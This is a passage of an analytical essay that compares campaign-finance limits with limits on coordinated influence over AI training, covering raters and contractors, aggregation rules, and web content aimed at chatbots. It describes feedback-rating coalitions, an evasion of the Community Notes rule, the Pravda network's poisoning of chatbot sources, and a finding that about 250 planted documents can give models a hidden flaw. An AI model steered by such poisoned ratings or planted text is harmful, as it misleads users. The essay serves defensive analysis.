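Suppose the 10,000 ratings in the abortion example average 0. If 500 raters who would honestly have reported 0 agree to report 1, the average rises by 500/10,000, or 0.05. Each person moves it by only 0.0001, half of what the cap on a single rating allows. The total shift is slightly larger than the 0.048 caused by 500 fake accounts, because the 500 raters replace their own moderate ratings instead of adding new ones. Using the median would not help much, since it would rise by about 0.053 if the other 9,500 ratings were spread evenly from −1 to 1.

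Differential privacy doesn't solve the problem either, because its guarantee weakens as a coalition grows. When t people act together, it limits their effect on an expected benefit to a factor of e^(tε), which is about 148 when ε = 0.1 and t = 50. If honest reports would give someone an expected benefit of 50 points on a scale of 0 to 100, the limit under collusion is about 7,400 points, which is no constraint because the scale stops at 100.

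A coalition can achieve this factor when opinion is evenly split. Suppose the developer uses the exponential mechanism with ε = 0.1, everyone else's ratings add up to 0, and 50 people whose honest rating is −1 agree to report 1. The sum of the ratings rises from −50 to 50, and the chance that the model shares opinions rises from 7.6% to 92.4%, which multiplies the odds by 148. If everyone else's ratings had added up to 500, the model would almost certainly have shared opinions whatever the 50 did.

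A smaller ε could protect against coalitions, but the developer would have to ignore more of what people want. The table shows the ε needed to limit a coalition of each size to a factor of 1.105, the same protection that ε = 0.1 gives against one person.

| Size of coalition | ε needed | Chance of sharing opinions if 10,000 ratings average 0.01 | Chance if they average 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 99.3% | almost 100% |
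| 50 | 0.002 | 52.5% | 99.3% |
| 500 | 0.0002 | 50.2% | 62.2% |

With protection against 50 people, the model would still follow a strong preference. With protection against 500, it would act against a clear preference for sharing opinions (an average of 0.5) nearly 40% of the time.

### Who could organize raters

An annotation contractor, a company that recruits and pays raters for developers, has the most direct control over what they report because it chooses them, trains them and can dismiss them. It can change the result even without a political aim, for example if a manager tells all the raters to prefer longer answers. Raters' judgments can also shift together without any instruction if they use the same AI tool. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that between 33% and 46% of the crowd workers on a summarizing task had used a language model for it.

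Some early training data came from very few people. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, according to its 2022 paper, and most comparisons were judged by only one of them. If they had all done equal work, each would have supplied 2.5% of the data, 250 times the share of one person among 10,000. In a 2022 Anthropic project in which workers tried to provoke harmful answers, about 50 of roughly 300 workers produced about 80% of the attempts. Developers now run larger operations and rarely publish comparable figures, so these older figures are a poor guide to current practice.

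A developer can prevent this concentration when it designs the data collection. For the PRISM dataset, published in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for up to six conversations and collected just over 8,000 from about 1,400 people.

A company whose 20,000 employees use a chatbot could ask them all to mark down answers that favour a competitor. Some developers limit this risk; OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on business customers' data by default. A large customer may also find it easier to ask the developer directly for the change it wants than to organize its employees' ratings.

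A campaign group has less control over its members than an employer has over its staff, but it can reach many more people. It could email 100,000 supporters and ask them to press thumbs-down whenever a model describes a disputed war in certain words. Each supporter would use a real account once or twice, so bot detection and rating limits would not exclude them.

In the best-known coordinated effort against a chatbot, users got Microsoft's Tay to post racist messages on Twitter in 2016, and the company withdrew it within a day. Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". Many of the messages came from a feature that let users tell Tay to repeat their words, so the episode only loosely resembles training on ratings.

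In a more recent campaign, which was open and apparently sincere, users protested under the slogan "keep4o" after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. They used public pressure instead of ratings, and within days the company restored the older model for paying customers. There appears to be no public record of an organized group of real users steering a major chatbot through its rating buttons, though a developer might not notice such a group or might not disclose it.

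### A joint cap, and the problem of honest agreement

A developer could copy the shared limit for PACs and cap the combined weight of raters who work for one employer. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 raters work for one contractor, whose instruction raises each of their ratings by 0.5. The average rating rises by 0.2 without a joint cap, but by only 0.025 if the developer limits the contractor's raters to 5% of the total weight.

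Under the cap, each of the contractor's 4,000 raters would count for about a thirteenth as much as a rater outside the group, even if the contractor had given no instructions and they had all judged independently. If the contractor employed most of the raters who spoke Swahili, the cap would reduce the influence of the people best placed to judge Swahili answers. The developer could apply the cap only to disputed questions of value, not to ratings of accuracy or grammar.

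A joint cap would also need a test for common control, or the contractor could divide its workforce among several subsidiaries. The FEC's signs of common control would work fairly well here, since a developer could ask who owns each supplier, who manages the raters and who pays them. However, the cap would not limit the influence of the developer, which writes the instructions that every contractor passes on.

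Campaign groups are harder to handle because they have no payroll. Suppose 500 wheelchair users mark down a model's travel advice in the same week, after a disability organization points out that it recommends stations without lifts. Their ratings would look much like those of 500 customers paid in vouchers to mark down a competitor's products. The wheelchair users are reporting what they believe, and the organization has only drawn their attention to the problem. The data doesn't show raters' motives, and a filter that discarded sudden agreement would discard some of the most useful corrections.

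Community Notes, the system by which users of the social network X add context to posts, uses an aggregation rule that avoids the question of motive. It estimates how each person will rate a note roughly as follows:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system estimates raters' viewpoints from past ratings and publishes a note only if its helpfulness score is high enough. When 500 like-minded people approve a note that others reject, the formula attributes most of their approval to their shared viewpoint, whether they coordinated or not, so a note needs support from people who usually disagree. A developer could score AI answers in a similar way.

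A coalition could get round this rule by having some members rate like the other side for months before supporting the coalition's cause. The rule also holds back accurate statements that only one side accepts. If only the wheelchair users cared about lifts, their complaint might look like a minority viewpoint, and the model would keep recommending the wrong stations until a member of staff checked.

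## Influence outside the capped channel: independent spending and published content

Fake accounts and coalitions work through the capped channel, by sending more ratings or gifts that each respect the limit. People with enough money can also spend outside it. In 2026 federal law let Elon Musk give a Senate candidate $3,500 per election. According to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026), he also spent at least $215 million supporting one candidate, Ken Paxton of Texas, mostly through groups that the limit doesn't cover. More than 61,000 people would have had to give $3,500 each to match him.

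Someone who never rates an AI model's answers can still influence the model by publishing text for it to read, doing business with its developer, or lobbying for laws that the developer must obey.

### Two rulings in 2010

Since *Buckley*, individuals have been free to spend any amount on their own political advertisements if they don't coordinate with a candidate, but corporations and unions did not have the same freedom. Citizens United, a conservative non-profit corporation, made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it to cable subscribers during the 2008 primaries, when the law barred it from paying for such broadcasts out of its general funds. In January 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the ban by five votes to four, reasoning that independent spending does not corrupt, whoever pays for it.

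The group SpeechNow.org wanted to pool individuals' money for independent advertisements, but the law treated it as a PAC, so nobody could give it more than $5,000 a year. Two months after *Citizens United*, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a unanimous federal appeals court in Washington extended the Supreme Court's reasoning. It held that if independent spending can't corrupt, neither can a gift to a group that only spends independently, so the government may not limit those gifts. The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, and that summer the FEC let such groups take money from corporations and unions as well.

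These groups became known as super PACs. They may raise and spend unlimited sums, but they must report their donors and may not give to candidates or coordinate advertising with them. A billionaire could already have bought advertisements alone in 2009, but a super PAC also offered professional staff and other people's money. *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet, 2026) compares the 40 largest donors at each midterm since *Citizens United* and finds that newer industries such as cryptocurrency surged while organized labour disappeared from the list.

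### Whether the limit on gifts still matters

The law professor Albert Alschuler argued in 2015 that the two rulings had left limits on gifts to candidates with little effect. A donor who has reached the limit can give $3 million to a super PAC that exists only to elect the same candidate, who will usually find out. Alschuler thought the appeals court's extra step was a mistake, because a gift can corrupt even if the advertisement it pays for does not. *Buckley* allowed limits on gifts to candidates because a politician may feel indebted to the giver, even though the advertisements those gifts pay for corrupt nobody. A politician may feel just as indebted to someone who gives to a super PAC.

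Maine's voters acted on this argument in 2024 by approving a $5,000 limit on contributions to super PACs. A federal judge blocked the law the following year.

Defenders of the rulings start from free speech. The Court wrote in *Buckley* that government may not judge political spending to be "wasteful, excessive, or unwise". *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (Issacharoff and Karlan, 1999) quotes that passage at length and repeats *Buckley*'s point that outside money is less useful to a candidate than a gift. A super PAC also pays more for airtime, because federal law entitles only candidates to a broadcaster's lowest rates shortly before an election. Paxton's case gives some support to the claim that outside money is less useful. His opponent, James Talarico, used Musk's spending to attack him, and Paxton lost with just under 43% of the vote.

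But a discount on each outside dollar matters little when outside spending is unlimited. Even if an outside dollar were worth only a tenth as much to Paxton as a dollar contributed to his campaign, $215 million in outside spending would have been worth $21.5 million in contributions, more than 6,000 times what Musk could give him for one election.

Outside money has also bought favours. The Ohio energy company FirstEnergy and its affiliates paid about $60 million to a non-profit that Larry Householder, the speaker of the state's House of Representatives, secretly controlled. Householder then pushed through a law worth more than $1 billion to the company's nuclear plants, and a jury convicted him of racketeering in 2023. Defenders of *Citizens United* can fairly say that this group was never independent, but outsiders had little chance of noticing because it did not have to publish its donors.

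### How donors stay hidden

In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure requirements. A super PAC must name its donors, but a donor may be another organization. Under federal tax law, a non-profit that promotes "social welfare" may spend money on politics if that is not its main activity, and it generally doesn't have to reveal who funds it. A donor can therefore give to the non-profit, which gives to the super PAC, which reports only the non-profit's name. Critics call money given this way "dark money".

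Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly 200 million and counting* (2026) reports that the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that supports Republican Senate candidates, received $24.29 million from its affiliated non-profit, One Nation, in June 2026. Democrats use the same method. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that undisclosed donors helped fund the Democratic Senate Majority PAC, which spent $333 million.

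Donors can also delay disclosure until voters can no longer act on it. CNBC counted 22 super PACs that formed in the last ten weeks of the 2026 race and spent about $637 million (Cameron 2026, *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*). The final reports before the election covered donations only up to 14 October.

Nobody knows exactly how much money comes from hidden donors. The research group OpenSecrets put the figure for 2024 at $1.35 billion. *Money in Politics Roundup* (Petry, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favours tighter rules, put it at $1.9 billion. For the 2026 elections, the journalist Legum (2026) counted $1.4 billion by mid-October, more than six times the figure at the same point in 2018. That count leaves out online and early television advertisements that don't expressly tell people how to vote, so the true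 total is higher.

### The 2026 midterms

Musk gave more than anyone else, but counts of his total differ. Hindustan Times put it at $486 million in early December, before one large committee had filed its last report. After further filings, Infobae's *Elon Musk donó más de 500 millones de dólares en las elecciones* (2026) put it at $515 million. The later figure is probably more complete, though Musk's own super PAC returned $20.3 million to him after the election.

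His share was unusual, but outside spending as a whole depends on very few people. Cameron cites an OpenSecrets finding that 1% of donors supplied 98% of the donations to outside groups, and that 100 individuals accounted for 64% of the spending.

Outside groups reported spending $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, while candidates raised $3.33 billion, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). Outside groups spent more than candidates raised in Senate races ($2.37 billion against $1.29 billion) but less in House races ($1.33 billion against $2.04 billion). Legum gives a figure of $7.4 billion for super PACs and hybrid PACs, which keep separate accounts for capped gifts and unlimited spending. Semblen counted only reported spending for or against named candidates, while committees also pay for staff and pass money to one another.

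Most of the largest donors' money went to the side that lost. Semblen traced at least $1.03 billion to the 25 largest individual donors to outside groups, with $849 million going to the Republican side and $173 million to the Democratic side. Democrats won both chambers, gaining at least 45 House seats and nine in the Senate. Two of the 40 candidates whom Musk backed with at least $100,000 won. PaidForPolitics calculates in *Did the money win?* (2026) that only 44% of the outside money in decided general-election races supported the winner.

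These results are weak evidence that outside money has no effect. The president's party usually loses seats at a midterm, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran. Paxton might have done worse without Musk, as Musk suggested when he said he felt foolish about spending so much. Semblen found that the better-funded side won 330 of 366 decided races, but that is no better evidence that money wins races, since incumbents and favourites attract more money anyway, as Semblen points out. A donor may also gain influence over a politician who loses a few allies but keeps their own seat, which election results don't measure.

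### Money for and against AI regulation

Two networks of political groups fought over AI policy in these elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation, while Public First wants stricter oversight. Public First's non-profit arm, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Public Citizen, which opposes corporate money in politics, gives Leading the Future's income in *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) compares the two networks' results.

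| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $75.1 million (July 2026) | more than $80 million (30 June 2026) |
| Money spent by the election | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI regulation bill, lost his Democratic primary for the US House in June, so the side that spent less on the race won. The networks' overall success rates aren't comparable, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had little record on AI.

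Both networks used organizations that make donors harder to identify. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Public First Action, a non-profit that can keep its donors' names private, sent nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in the second quarter of 2026. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this arrangement broke the disclosure rules.

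These donors can affect AI models through the law. A legislature that required caps on feedback, or barred states from requiring them, would change every developer's training at once. A cap on ratings would not limit what anyone spends to elect that legislature.

### Whether money simply moves

Issacharoff and Karlan predicted much of this in 1999, before super PACs existed. They compared political money to water, which has to go somewhere. If spending helps to win elections, people who want to win will keep spending under any set of rules. A cap on gifts without a cap on spending leaves candidates with an unlimited need for money and a limited supply. Candidates then spend their time fundraising, while large donors turn to groups that voters can't hold to account. On this argument, a cap can do harm by taking control of campaigns away from candidates.

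The law professors saw the same pattern in apportionment. Once the courts required equal districts, politicians put their effort into gerrymandering.

Their argument depends on two quantities that people often confuse: how much of the blocked money moves to other channels, and how much influence each dollar keeps after moving. Suppose a cap blocks $100 in gifts, and each of those dollars would have bought a dollar's worth of influence.

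| Share that moves elsewhere | Influence of each moved dollar, compared with a gift | Influence remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $0 |
| 80% | Half as much | $40 |
| 100% | The same | $100 |
| 80% | One and a half times as much | $120 |

In the second row, total spending falls by only 20% but influence falls by 60%, so looking only at spending would understate the cap's effect. In the last row, the cap backfires. Evidence that money has moved is therefore not enough to show that a cap has failed.

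To show that a cap reduces influence, a researcher would have to follow the same donors through every channel open to them, compare places with different rules, and measure what donors got. The best evidence on what donors got is from Colombia, where they received fewer public contracts under tighter limits. If donors had simply shifted their influence to other channels, they should have received just as many contracts.

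*Citizens United* removed the bans on independent spending by corporations and unions that some states had before 2010, so researchers can compare those states with the rest. The economists Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams found in 2016 that the ruling raised Republican candidates' chances of winning state house seats by about four percentage points in the affected states. Those states may have been changing for other reasons, and 2010 was a strong year for Republicans, but the estimate is evidence against the view that restrictions never matter because donors can always get around them.

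The 2026 elections also showed that candidates' own capped fundraising still matters, even though outside money gave Republicans a large advantage on the air in many places. KJZZ's *Democrats — and Elon Musk — continue to dominate midterm campaign fundraising* (2026) reports that in the 13 most competitive Senate races, Democratic or independent candidates raised nearly five times as much as their Republican opponents from July to September. Talarico's campaign reported raising about $60 million in that quarter, which would take at least 17,000 donors giving $3,500 each, and he relied on many small donors.

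The water comparison therefore describes the largest donors well, since only they have millions to redirect. A person who can spare $50 has no reason to look for another route, because $50 is below the cap.

### Text written for chatbots

Before anyone rates a language model's answers, the model is trained on text, much of it from public websites. Many chatbots also search the web while writing an answer. Anyone can publish a page that may reach the model by either path. Just as independent spenders don't need a candidate's permission, publishers don't need the developer's, and a limit on ratings doesn't restrict what they publish.

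The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. The sites are clumsy and have few human readers, so researchers began to suspect that search engines and chatbots were the intended audience. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025 the company tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

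That figure overstates how often an ordinary user would see the network's claims. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had promoted, and some of its questions imitated a person trying to produce propaganda. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots later in 2025 and found disinformation in 5% of the answers and links to Pravda sites in 8%, often in answers that warned the user about the claim. They concluded that these links appeared mainly when reliable sources had barely covered the subject, a gap researchers call a data void. On their evidence, the network has had little effect on chatbots so far.

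One author can more easily dominate a subject that few others have written about. If somebody publishes 400 misleading pages, those pages make up 0.4% of the total on a subject with 100,000 honest pages, but 95% on a subject with 20. The feedback-poisoning experiments pointed to a similar risk for obscure subjects. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute also found that a roughly constant number of planted documents, about 250, could give models of very different sizes a hidden flaw, so a larger body of training text does not reliably dilute one author's contribution.

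Governments have started to pay for such work openly. In September 2025 an American firm, Clock Tower X, registered with the US Department of Justice as an agent working for Israel, under a $6 million contract that ran through the advertising group Havas. The firm's founder, Brad Parscale, once managed Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Its tasks included creating websites and content to "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", meaning to change how chatbots describe things. The stated tasks are good evidence of what the client wanted, but they don't show that any chatbot's answers changed.

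Much writing for chatbots is ordinary marketing. A hotel that wants a chatbot to recommend it may rewrite its website to make it easier to quote. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues found in a 2024 paper that adding statistics, quotations and citations could make a source up to 40% more visible in answers generated from search results. Some of these changes also make a page more useful to people, so a developer can't treat every attempt to influence a model as an attack.

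Voters who see a political ad know that somebody is trying to persuade them, and in the United States the ad must usually name its sponsor. A chatbot's user sees an answer in the chatbot's own words. If a claim in the answer came from a web search, the answer may include a link, but if the model learned the claim during training, even the developer may be unable to trace its source.

### Instructions, partnerships and lobbying

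A developer's own staff have the most direct route to influence over its model. In the abortion example, an employee who edits the model's written instructions can tell it never to share an opinion, and the 10,000 ratings then hardly matter. The clearest examples come from xAI, the AI company owned by Musk, who was also the largest donor in American politics. In May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and the company blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. Two months later, users noticed that a new version searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on disputed subjects. The company then changed the instructions.

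Partnerships with AI developers give some publishers an advantage over others. In December 2023, OpenAI agreed to pay the German publisher Axel Springer for its journalism, which ChatGPT would summarize and link to. Such an agreement can improve answers, since a professional newsroom checks its facts. But a newspaper that has no contract, or that blocks the developer's software, may have less influence on what millions of people read. Readers' payments and raters' votes played no part in the two companies' decision.

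Governments can influence AI models as customers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". A company that wants federal contracts has a strong reason to adjust its models, and if it adjusts the version that everyone uses, the government also influences the answers given to people who never voted for it. Companies and campaign groups can lobby the officials who write the standards.

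### Disclosure, source weighting and watching the substitutes

Disclosure is the mildest remedy, and it sometimes works. Talarico could campaign against Musk's money because the public knew about it, and the Clock Tower contract is public because American law requires agents of foreign governments to register. A similar rule for AI might require developers to publish their partnerships, their models' standing instructions and the names of organizations that ask them for changes. Domestic companies that write for chatbots would remain hidden, since they don't have to register as foreign agents. Non-profits in campaign finance show that a disclosure rule also needs to reach the original source of the money, not just the last organization to handle it.

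Developers can decide how much a web page should count, while election officials have no such control over how advertisements influence voters. A developer could treat a network of near-identical sites as one source, much as it could average one person's 300 ratings before counting them. On the subject with 400 misleading pages and 20 honest ones, the misleading pages would then count as one source in 21, or about 5% instead of 95%. Operators can respond by varying the text and hiding who owns each site, so the developer would face the same problem as with fake accounts.

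Weighting also gives the developer more power. A rule that favoured established newspapers would do little for speakers of a language with few of them, and it might suppress a local site that was right about a corrupt mayor. Alyukov and colleagues' explanation suggests that it would be less risky to find subjects that lack reliable text and help people publish some, though that takes much longer than blocking a list of sites.

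Before tightening a cap on ratings, a developer should know where the influence might go next. A strict cap could drive campaigners from accounts, whose records the developer can inspect, to anonymous websites, which leave much less of a record. The developer could then end up with the same bias and fewer ways to detect it.

A developer could test whether a cap merely shifts influence into published content by choosing 200 disputed subjects and applying the cap to a random half of them. Over the following months, it would compare how much new text appeared online about each subject, how often employees or partners asked for changes, and how far the model's answers moved from the views of a random sample of users. If the answers on the capped subjects stayed closer to the sample's views than the answers on the other subjects did, the cap would have reduced influence. If they drifted just as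 far while new websites about the capped subjects multiplied, the influence would have moved to those websites. The test would be slow, because text published today may not reach a model until its next round of training, and it would miss any campaign that aimed at all 200 subjects at once.
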